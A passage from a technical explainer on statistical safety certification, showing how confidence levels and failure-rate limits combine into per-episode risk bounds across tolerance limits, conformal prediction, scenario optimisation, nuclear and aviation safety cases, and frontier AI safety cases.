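No policy is likely to pass the test and then fail the next episode, because a very safe policy rarely fails and a dangerous one rarely passes the test. If a policy fails each episode with probability p, the probability of both is p(1 − p)^299. The derivative is (1 − p)^298 (1 − 300p), so this probability is highest at p = 1/300. A policy with that failure rate passes the test 37% of the time and then fails one episode in 300, which gives a probability of 0.00123. The combined bound is 48 times as high.

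Different training data may produce policies with different failure probabilities p, but the average of p(1 − p)^299 across those policies cannot exceed the expression's maximum, 0.00123. This bound therefore holds for any training method, as long as the test episodes are independent of the training data and the team tests only one candidate.

This calculation counts a refusal as a safe episode. If the operator instead runs a fallback that fails in exactly 1% of episodes, the total risk is

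0.01 + (p − 0.01)(1 − p)^299,

which never exceeds 0.0101. The combined bound for the same arrangement is still 0.0595.

Like any marginal failure probability, the 0.00123 is not the failure rate of a policy that has passed.

### A limit chosen from the data

Sometimes the data determine the limit itself. Suppose a team measures a robot's stopping distance in 299 independent runs and puts a fence at the longest distance observed. The robot fails if it stops beyond the fence. If it makes one more independent run under the same conditions, each of the 300 distances is equally likely to be the longest, ignoring ties, so the probability that the robot fails on the new run is exactly 1/300.

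This fence has the same certificate as the tested policy. Its failure rate V exceeds 1% only if none of the 299 distances falls in the top 1% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.99^299, or 0.0495. The same argument works for any threshold t, so P(V > t) = (1 − t)^299. This curve gives the exact distribution here, but it was only an upper limit for the zero-failure test.

The difference between 0.0033 and 0.00123 comes from how the fence is placed. Suppose the team fixed the fence before testing the robot. To pass and then fail, the robot must stop short of the fence 299 times and go past it on the next run. The new distance must therefore be the largest of the 300, which has probability 1/300, and the fence must lie between the largest and second-largest distances. Even at the worst position for a fixed fence, it lies between them only about 37% of the time. If the team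 instead places the fence at the largest of the first 299 distances, it always lies between the top two when the new distance is the largest, because it is at the second-largest distance.

### Tolerance limits and the Beta law

The calculation also works when some observed values exceed the limit. The n sorted observations divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and a new value is equally likely to land in any of them. A limit at the kth largest observation has k gaps above it, so the next value exceeds the limit with probability k/(n + 1).

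The full distribution of V follows from counting. V exceeds t exactly when fewer than k of the n values fall in the top fraction t of the distribution:

P(V > t) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n, i) tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i values out of n. This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and its mean is k/(n + 1).

Hulsman traces the result to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 studied what are now called tolerance limits. These limits contain at least a stated proportion of a population with a stated confidence. Wilks found that the distribution of the proportion contained depends only on which ordered observations serve as limits, not on the population. Abraham Wald extended the method to several dimensions in 1943, and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947.

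The table below gives the smallest n that achieves ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 for three values of k. The fixed-policy column is for a test that tolerates k − 1 failures. The combined bound is 0.0595 in every row.

| k | n | Fixed policy passes, then fails (at most) | Next value exceeds a limit set from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 473 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 628 | 0.0022 | 0.0048 |

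With more data, the limit can leave out more observations and still meet the same guarantee, so the risk in the last column rises towards ε, reaching about 0.0084 at n = 10,000. It stays below ε because a quantity with this Beta distribution exceeds its own mean with probability at least 1/e, or about 0.37. If V exceeds ε only 5% of the time, its mean must be below ε. That mean is the marginal failure probability, so under the Beta law ε bounds the risk without adding δ.

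Split conformal prediction works the same way. It fits a model on one part of the data and uses the errors on another part, the calibration set, to decide how wide to make its prediction sets. The model is fixed before calibration, so the calibration errors are independent values like the stopping distances. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives the two-level guarantee for this method from the binomial sum above. Hulsman proves that ties among the errors can only lower the failure rate relative to the Beta law.

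In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) use the Beta law to choose the settings. To keep the failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, they run the method at an average failure probability slightly below ε, by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also point out that the guarantee on the average only requires every ordering of the old and new data to be equally likely, while the two-level guarantee needs the stronger assumption that the data are independent.

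### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation applies the same idea to designs with several adjustable numbers. The designer draws N random conditions, such as samples of future demand, and picks the cheapest design that satisfies all of them. V is the probability that this design fails to satisfy a new condition. Setting a single reserve to cover the highest of 299 sampled demands is the same problem as the fence.

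Suppose the design has d adjustable numbers, the problem has a unique solution, and it is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Then at most d of the N sampled conditions determine the solution, in that removing any one of them would allow a better design. If the design fails a new condition, that condition is one of the determining conditions in the problem with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 conditions are determining, and the new one is no more likely to be among them than any other, so the marginal failure probability is at most d/(N + 1).

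*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) restates in full a theorem by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. The probability that V exceeds t is at most the Beta formula with k = d, and equals it if exactly d conditions always determine the solution.

Calafiore notes that designers often choose N large enough to make δ as small as 10⁻¹², which makes the combined bound practically equal to ε. With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, this δ requires 2,750 samples. The marginal failure probability is then at most 1/2,751, or about 0.00036, so the combined bound is at least 27 times too high. Almost all of this excess comes from treating every design with a true certificate as if its failure rate were exactly ε.

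In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013), Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues tested the average in a simulation. Their controller replans at every step using K random samples of future disturbances. They integrated the tail bound to show that the average violation probability was at most 2/(K + 1) in their example, so a 10% limit required 19 samples. The system violated its constraints in 9.87% of 10,000 steps.

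With 19 samples, the tail formula allows the violation probability to exceed 10% in up to 42% of draws. Putting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.42 into the combined bound gives 0.478, almost five times the observed rate. Schildbach and colleagues report that earlier methods needed about 400 samples and had violations in only about 0.05% of steps. Those methods also allowed for more determining conditions than necessary, so requiring high confidence explains only part of the difference.

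A known distribution for V can even give the risk of a design that has passed a test. Calafiore analyses a procedure that tests each design on fresh samples and starts again with new data if it does badly. Suppose exactly d conditions always determine the solution, and the test accepts a design only if it has no failures in m samples. The test multiplies the density of V by a factor proportional to (1 − v)^m, so among accepted designs V has mean

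d / (N + m + 1).

With d = 1, N = 100 and m = 199, this is 1/300, and the procedure needs about three attempts on average. The two-level guarantee isn't enough to calculate this figure, because it doesn't give the distribution of V before the test.

### When the Beta law holds

Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, identifies what these examples have in common. In each case, a few sample points determine which future observations the method accepts. He calls these points the boundary and requires two things of them:

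- if the method runs without some of the points, it accepts all the missing ones exactly when none of them belongs to the boundary;
- deleting accepted points outside the boundary leaves the boundary unchanged.

If both conditions hold and the boundary always has k points, V has the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. If the number of boundary points varies but never exceeds k, the same distribution gives an upper bound on P(V > t).

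The number of boundary points in one data set is not a safe value for k. Suppose a team records force and speed in 20 runs of a robot arm and sets a limit at the largest value of each. One run may set both limits, or two runs may set one each. If force and speed are independent, the mean failure rate is 0.093 in both cases. When one run sets both limits, the count is 1, and the Beta formula with k = 1 gives 0.048, about half the true value. With k = 2, the largest possible count, it gives 0.095.

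The calculated risk can also be too low. Calafiore considers a rule that accepts a new pair of scores if some calibration run was at least as bad on both. With 20 runs and uniformly distributed scores, the Beta mean is too low when the boundary has two points (0.095 instead of 0.126) and too high when it has nine (0.429 instead of 0.315). His theorem gives the exact correction, which depends on how the probability of each boundary size changes with the sample size. If the probability of the observed size doesn't change, the Beta law holds for that size.

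Another of his examples breaks the second condition. Points fall at random on a circle, and the rule rejects any new point that lands in the largest gap between neighbours. Two endpoints describe the gap, which suggests k = 2. But with 20 points, the mean failure rate is about 0.18, nearly twice the Beta mean of 2/21. Deleting a point elsewhere on the circle can merge two gaps into a new largest one, so the two endpoints alone don't determine the result.

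Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, two relatives of split conformal prediction, have no Beta law. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every possible answer and keeps the average failure probability below a chosen α. The jackknife+ refits the model with each data point left out in turn and guarantees only that this average stays below 2α. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that both methods can have a failure rate close to 1 with probability close to α. In their extreme case the failure rate is otherwise 0, so the combined bound with ε = 0 and δ = α is exact.

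Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for full conformal prediction, using an algorithm that assigns a whole number to every data point. It sums the training points' numbers and takes a remainder, which determines whether nearly all future predictions fail. Nobody would use such an algorithm. The inequality in Bian and Barber also gives no information at α = 0.1 until there are about 38,000 data points, but their result still rules out a universal guarantee that these methods avoid the worst case.

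### A cap on the failure rate

Some systems limit how badly any policy can behave. If every policy that the method can return has a failure rate of at most v_max, the curve is zero to the right of v_max. For v_max ≥ ε, the bound becomes

E[V] ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ · v_max.

In the running example, this is 0.0345 for v_max = 0.5 and 0.0145 for v_max = 0.1. For v_max = 1, it equals the combined bound.

An independent emergency brake might provide such a cap. If it prevents nine out of ten collisions whatever the policy does, at most one episode in ten can end in a collision. The cap has to hold for the policies with false certificates, and a brake that stopped 90% of collisions under the old policy may do worse under a new one that drives faster on wet roads.

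The bound is higher if the cap is uncertain. Suppose v_max = 0.1 and the method has at most a 1% probability of returning a policy above this cap. The area to the right of 0.1 can then be as large as 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which raises the bound from 0.0145 to 0.0235.

### Loose inequalities

The stated δ can also be much larger than the true probability of a false certificate. A team that runs the 14,979 clean episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires would report a δ of 5%, but a policy that fails 1% of the time passes that test with probability below 10⁻⁶⁵. Using this probability instead of 5% lowers the combined bound from 0.0595 to 0.01. The exact chance that a fixed policy passes the test and then fails the next episode is at most 0.000025.

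Vovk gives both a Hoeffding version and an exact version of the guarantee for split conformal prediction, and calls the first "somewhat crude". If the limit is set at the largest of 299 calibration errors, the Hoeffding version only guarantees, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 7.4%. Another version in the same paper, which is better suited to small failure rates, gives 3.2%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 1.0%. The true probability that the failure rate exceeds 7.4% is about one in ten billion.

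The exact calculation requires independent yes-or-no outcomes and a known rule for acceptance.

### When the combined bound must be kept

A regulator who receives only the numbers ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 has to use 0.0595, because the die-rolling method could have produced them. To use 0.00123 instead, the regulator would need a test record showing that the team fixed one policy before the test, ran 299 independent episodes under the conditions of use, and would have rejected the policy after any failure. The 1/300 figure for the fence likewise requires independent runs and a limit set at the largest observation.

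The worst case also remains for *a*, the probability that an assumption behind the test is false. The bound for a fixed policy becomes

a + (1 − a) × 0.00123.

With *a* = 0.02 this is 0.0212, almost all of which comes from *a*. With the same doubt, the combined bound is 0.0783.

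## How have safety assessors used the combined figure?

Testing cannot remove doubt about the assumptions behind the test. Bloomfield and colleagues consider weaknesses in the supporting argument the greatest difficulty in judging safety-critical software. They arrived at the expression x + y − xy while looking for a way to include such doubt in the final figure.

Safety assessors used the figure in safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Much of the software in these cases acts only when it is needed, such as when a reactor has to shut down. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. A demand corresponds to an episode, and the failure rate corresponds to the probability of failure on demand, or pfd.

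The assessor claims that the pfd is below y and assigns a probability x, the doubt, to the claim being false. Here y corresponds to ε and x to δ, but x is a degree of belief. Experts find it very hard to assign a probability to every possible pfd, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask only for y and x and assume the worst about the rest of the distribution. The result is one number that engineers can enter into the risk calculation for a whole plant.

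### Arguing for 10⁻⁴ and claiming 10⁻³

Bloomfield and colleagues had seen this reasoning in real safety cases. When a plant needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³, the engineers collect enough evidence to argue for 10⁻⁴, then claim only 10⁻³ and treat the factor of ten as compensation for their remaining doubt.

For this to work in the worst case, the doubt x about the stronger claim must satisfy

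x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x ≤ 0.001, or x ≤ 0.0009 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0009.

To meet a target of 10⁻³, the engineers need 99.91% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.9% confidence. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the required confidence exceeds 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe it.

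Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give a bolder version that turns 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ into certainty about 10⁻³. The combined bound for that belief is 0.01001, about ten times the claimed 10⁻³.

The practice is easier to defend if a false claim is only moderately false. An assessor with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴ can safely claim 10⁻³ as long as the pfd averages no more than about 0.09 in the other 1% of cases:

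0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.001.

That requires a second judgement, about how bad the system would be if the first were wrong, and the factor of ten doesn't provide that judgement.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that act on demand, SIL 2 means an average pfd between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 1 means one between 0.01 and 0.1.

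An assessor's most likely value for the pfd can lie well inside SIL 2 while the mean lies outside it. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor whose most likely value is 0.003 and whose uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. With little uncertainty, the mean is 0.004. When wider uncertainty reduces confidence in SIL 2 or better to 67%, the mean rises to 0.01, because very high values raise an average more than very low ones reduce it. The combined bound at 67% confidence would be about 0.34, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the assessor's belief.

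To see whether real beliefs are lopsided in this way, they asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge one safety function, taken from a public case study in a nuclear research project. The experts gave their judgements in four phases:

- after a 20-minute presentation of the system;
- after each had asked for further information and received it individually, where it existed;
- after a presentation to the whole group of everything that anyone had received;
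- after a discussion of their judgements with one another.

Three of the 12 assessors doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it belonged in SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. That is well below 0.109, the combined bound for 90% confidence in 0.01, so they evidently thought that if the system missed SIL 2, it would miss by a modest amount.

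The experiment compared the judgements only with one another, not with a measured pfd, so it doesn't show who was right. Bloomfield and colleagues use it only to argue that a lopsided distribution is plausible. Leaving out the three doubters also makes the result look better. If they had put the pfd at 0.1 and the other nine at 0.01, the average over all 12 would be 0.0325, compared with 0.01 for the nine alone.

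### Sizewell B

A prominent precedent for discounting a claim was the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Software ran the reactor's primary protection system, and a simpler hardware system backed it up. The plant's safety case originally required a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better from the software. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence.

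The engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ would be enough for the software, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. The software went through large-scale statistical testing only after licensing, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

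Bloomfield and colleagues cited Sizewell B as a case of lowering a claim because of doubt. Bishop and colleagues give a fuller account, explaining that this was possible only because the rest of the plant could make up the difference. They add that nobody had settled at the time how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or what to do with any remaining doubt. At one stage the argument seems to have been that 10⁻³ was so cautious, compared with 10⁻⁴, that everyone could treat it as the true value.

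A government study group later discussed a principle called ACARP, under which assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim. It would have accompanied the established British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not formally adopted it by 2011. However, the nuclear industry's 2006 safety principles required that an independent team check the finished software and that the test programme be independently assessed.

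### What do 4,602 clean demands show?

Bishop and colleagues consider a system that has handled 4,602 test demands without a failure, which supports a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence. The figure of 4,602 comes from a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the pfd exceeds t is then (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹. The prior has the same effect as one extra demand without a failure, so the calculation requires one fewer than the 4,603 demands in the zero-failure test.

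The same calculation gives the chance that the next demand fails. It is the mean of the updated belief,

1 / (n + 2) = 1 / 4,604 ≈ 0.00022.

The combined bound for y = 0.001 and x = 0.01 is 0.01099, about 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, because the bound is calculated as if the system always fails in that case, although the test has ruled that out.

But the lower figure depends heavily on the uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the probabilities that a uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd and assumed the worst case within each range. To claim with 99% probability that the next 46 demands would succeed, they needed 46,861 failure-free demands, compared with 4,602 under the full uniform prior. An assessor who can't defend the prior's exact shape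 may therefore need about ten times as much testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues look for a compromise between the combined bound and a full prior. The expert states one belief before the test, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005. Bayes' rule then multiplies the belief in each possible pfd, p, by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that pfd handles n demands without failure. The method uses whichever prior consistent with the stated belief makes failure on the next demand most probable.

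The worst prior again has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x at y and probability x at some higher value z. After n clean demands, the chance of failure on the next one is

[(1 − x) · y(1 − y)ⁿ + x · z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make this as large as possible. Before any testing, z is 1 and the formula gives the combined bound. Once the system has handled a demand, z = 1 is impossible, and the most damaging z is a compromise between failing often and surviving the test.

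With y = 0.0005, x = 0.01 and 50 clean demands, the worst z is about 0.02. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 demands, so the doubt shrinks from 1% to about 0.37%. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00057.

The first column of results below comes from this calculation. For the other columns, the expert also gives a probability that the system has no faults, which would make its pfd exactly 0. Every column starts from the same 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005.

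| Clean demands | Fault-free system not considered | 10% chance of no faults | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 1 | 0.003011 | 0.002961 | 0.002759 | 0.002558 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.000802 | 0.000599 | 0.000398 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000521 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 100 | 0.000537 | 0.000484 | 0.000278 | 0.000080 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000423 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

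One failure-free demand cuts the original figure by more than two thirds, and 50 cut it by about 95%. But unless the assessor allows for a fault-free system, the figure never falls below 0.0005, however long the test, because the worst-case prior places the whole 99% at exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues concede that most experts would find this limit too cautious after a long record without failures.

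An expert could lower the limit by stating a second belief about smaller values, but people are bad at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable judging whether a simple, formally verified system might be completely correct. This argument doesn't apply to a system that everyone knows is too complex to be free of faults.

In aviation, much can depend on this judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems must occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. With 95% prior confidence that the software has no critical faults, assessors need only about a tenth as many failure-free hours to support a given claim. The first aircraft can then enter service on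 a claim that covers only a few months, and their record supports the next claim. The 95% confidence has to come from how the engineers built and verified the software.

The method works best when the system has not failed. Salako and Muhammad show that after one failure, an assessor who has stated only a single belief can be left with no useful bound. If the assessor is 99% confident in that belief, the worst prior puts the 99% at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0. The failure rules that out, and the remaining 1% can lie arbitrarily close to certain failure. More successes don't help. To get a useful bound, the assessor has to have stated beliefs about at least three ranges of pfd.

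A prior is also conservative only for the measure it was chosen to bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst prior for one measure to bound another leads to unjustified optimism. For instance, the worst prior for the next demand may not be the worst for a system's whole working life.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies conservative Bayesian inference to catastrophic robot failures, for which operators will in effect collect only failure-free data. One example belief is 90% confidence that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe with probability below 0.001. Before any data are collected, that belief gives a combined bound of 0.1009.

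### Confidence in standards

Bloomfield and colleagues found that the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 required at least 70% confidence in hardware failure rate data but didn't mention confidence in its part on software. According to Bishop and colleagues, the 2000 text gave no guidance on how confident to be that a system belongs in its safety integrity level (SIL). Under the worst-case rule, a SIL 2 claim would need more than 99% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing the claimed SIL by at least two levels when the claim rests mainly on a well-run development process.

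Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. A software update would then reset the record to zero. They consider this too severe, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. In their method, the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The more confident they are, the more the old record counts.

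### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and checking safety cases. It breaks a top claim into smaller claims that rest on evidence. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound and look for objections to it before they assign probabilities.

The method originally combined these probabilities by multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because every additional claim lowers the result, even one that offers a second line of evidence for the same conclusion. Their 2025 replacement chooses the formula according to how the claims are related. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, the doubts multiply:

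0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence.

Adding the doubts would have given 85% rather than 99.5%. The higher figure depends on the two checks being different enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply it by the assessor's confidence that they are. If that confidence is 90%, the overall figure drops to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Like the combined bound, the multiplication assumes the worst case, treating the evidence as worthless if the checks are too similar. An assessor who fell back on the testing figure in that case would get 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

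They also describe a calculation from 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, which has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula for arguments that may be flawed. The assessor estimates what the risk would be if the argument were wrong, and can use 0.09 instead of 1 if there is reason to, as in the example of the 10⁻³ claim.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and regulators of the most capable AI systems have begun to consider safety cases too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the older Assurance 2.0 formulas to part of an argument about cyberattacks. According to the argument, if an AI system enables a new type of attack, its developer will take it offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the system.

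The calculation uses seven separate probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole, each must be about 99.3%, whether the assessor multiplies the probabilities or adds up their shortfalls from 100%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example with their new method. Each step depends on the success of the one before, so multiplication is the correct formula here and the new method doesn't improve the answer. With the inputs that the original study invented for illustration, confidence in the seven-day claim is only about 22%.

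Barrett and colleagues also describe a choice between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker one held with more. They write the overall belief in safety as an unspecified function of the two numbers. The product (1 − x)(1 − y) gives a lower limit for it, and the weaker claim can have the higher limit. For example, a claim of no risk, held with 95% confidence, guarantees a 95% probability of safety, while a claim of at most 1% risk, held with 99% confidence, guarantees 98%.

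To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose replacing human experts with a panel of language models that works through rounds of estimates, as in the Delphi method. Other people can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, but models that share a blind spot would make the same mistake. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier AI developers should assess confidence.

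### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

In work that NASA published in 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one type of example, an argument has 20 supporting claims, 19 strong and one very weak. If confidence is 95% in each strong claim and 5% in the weak one, a method that averages them gives about 90%, even though the weak claim may concern the hazard that destroys the system.

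Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject this argument at the logical stage, before anyone calculated an average. That deals with a claim at 5%, but a claim at 70% might pass the logical check, and the average would then be about 94%. Assessors therefore have to look at the individual figures as well as the average. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers this way, to find weak points and compare arguments.

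Another objection is that numbers look more precise than the evidence justifies. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on calculated risks that understated the uncertainty. Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood a "fair chance" of success differently.

Practitioners remain unconvinced by numerical confidence assessments. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2025 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, in which participants doubted that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number" or that the results would be trustworthy. The work involved may discourage them further. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) models how many decisions an assessor must make as an argument grows. The assessor may have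 to rate every piece of evidence and weight every link. A number may also go out of date once the system is in use, a problem that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses.

Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very difficult to obtain, but they still recommend trying because the search for doubts improves the safety case. Bishop and colleagues argue for numbers on the more basic ground that a regulator who is "sufficiently confident" in a failure probability of 10⁻³ and enters it into the plant calculation has treated the remaining doubt as zero. A 1% doubt could contribute up to ten times as much risk as the 10⁻³ itself.

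## How should ε and δ be chosen for a target risk per episode?

A team that fixes δ at 0.05 can't bring the combined bound below 0.05, however many episodes it runs. Going from 299 clean episodes to 29,956 lowers the bound only from 0.0595 to 0.0501. To meet a target risk r per episode, a team therefore has to choose δ below r.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives an extreme example in which certifying a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ at δ = 0.05 by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. The combined bound would still be 0.05, fifty million times the threshold. The alternative is to prove most inputs safe by symbolic reasoning. If the remaining inputs have a total probability of at most 10⁻⁹, the team needs no sampling and adds no statistical δ. If the team estimates the input probabilities from data, it must still allow for error in that estimate.

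### Settings in published work

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) certify a vendor's black-box policies, for which the buyer can only send in situations and observe the resulting actions. They run independent episodes and count an episode as failed if it misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. From the number of failures, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is δ. The buyer accepts the policy if this limit is no higher than the threshold.

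GS and colleagues use 90% confidence and a 5% threshold as example values. They treat these as separate choices: the confidence level controls statistical uncertainty, and the threshold is the risk the buyer will tolerate. For a single episode, the two can't be separated. A buyer who tolerates a 5% risk gets a combined bound of 14.5%, about two-thirds of which comes from the 10% doubt left by the confidence level.

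Other fields use quite different values of ε and δ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that a robot with no failures in 50 trials has a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on its failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) puts two-sided 99% intervals around the probability of harmful output. These intervals split the 1% chance of error equally between their two ends, so δ = 0.005 for the upper limit.

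*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) suggests 10% as a representative δ and lets the threshold depend on the application. Its example of a tolerance region contains 90% of future points with 99% probability. In scenario optimisation, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses a δ of one in a million.

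| Source | What is certified | ε | δ | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS and colleagues | black-box policies | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Curcio and colleagues | simulated robot controllers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| *Physical AI* | a robot, 50 clean trials | 0.058 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | a language model's output | depends on the data | 0.005 | at least 0.005 |
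| Bates and colleagues | a tolerance region | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| Zieglmeier and colleagues | a predictive controller | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.1000009 |
| *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* | a program | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Thomas and colleagues | predicted student grades | 0.05 grade points | about 0.05 | does not apply |
| Simão and colleagues | a new policy against the old | old rate plus a margin | none stated | can't be calculated |

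In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, ε limits the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, which isn't a probability.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy perform at most a margin ζ worse than the old one. If the old policy has to be estimated from data, the allowed probability of missing this requirement rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ accounts for error in the estimate. If δ and δ′ are both 5%, the total is 15%. In a helicopter simulation with 1,000 data sets, one version of the method produced a policy that beat the old one 99.6% of the time with 10,000 recorded steps and 76% of the time with 3,000.

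### The cheapest split

A zero-failure test needs about ln(1/δ)/ε episodes. When both numbers are small, the combined bound is close to ε + δ, so a target r leaves ε = r − δ. The number of episodes is then

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (r − δ).

Raising δ makes the numerator smaller but leaves less room for ε. The derivative is zero when ln(1/δ) = (r − δ)/δ, which rearranges to

δ(1 + ln(1/δ)) = r.

For r = 0.001, the solution is δ ≈ 0.000098 and ε ≈ 0.0009. The table compares a rounded version of this split with two others that also meet the target.

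| ε | δ | Clean episodes needed | Chance that a policy with V = 0.00001 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | about 70,100 | 50% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | about 15,200 | 86% |
| 0.0009 | 0.0001 | about 10,200 | 90% |

Engineers who argue for 10⁻⁴ in order to claim 10⁻³ need the split in the top row. Swapping the values of ε and δ in that row leaves the combined bound unchanged, but makes the test almost seven times shorter and less likely to reject a very good policy.

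The best share of the target risk r to assign to δ shrinks slowly as r falls. It is about 21% at r = 0.1, 13% at 0.01, 10% at 0.001 and 8% at 0.0001.

The target risk must also cover the chance that the test's assumptions are wrong. If the team thinks there is a 0.05% chance that its simulator omits a hazard, half of r = 0.001 remains for ε and δ, and the shortest test that meets the target grows from 10,200 episodes to about 22,000.

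A team can also start from a planned test of n episodes, because the optimal δ is 1/(n + 1). A test of 299 clean episodes limits V at every threshold, so the team can quote any pair with δ = (1 − ε)^299. Quoting ε = 0.0189 and δ = 0.0033 instead of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 lowers the combined bound from 0.0595 to 0.0222 with no extra episodes. A team that needs only 0.0595 could have planned 90 episodes instead of 299.

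### Why a small δ is usually cheap

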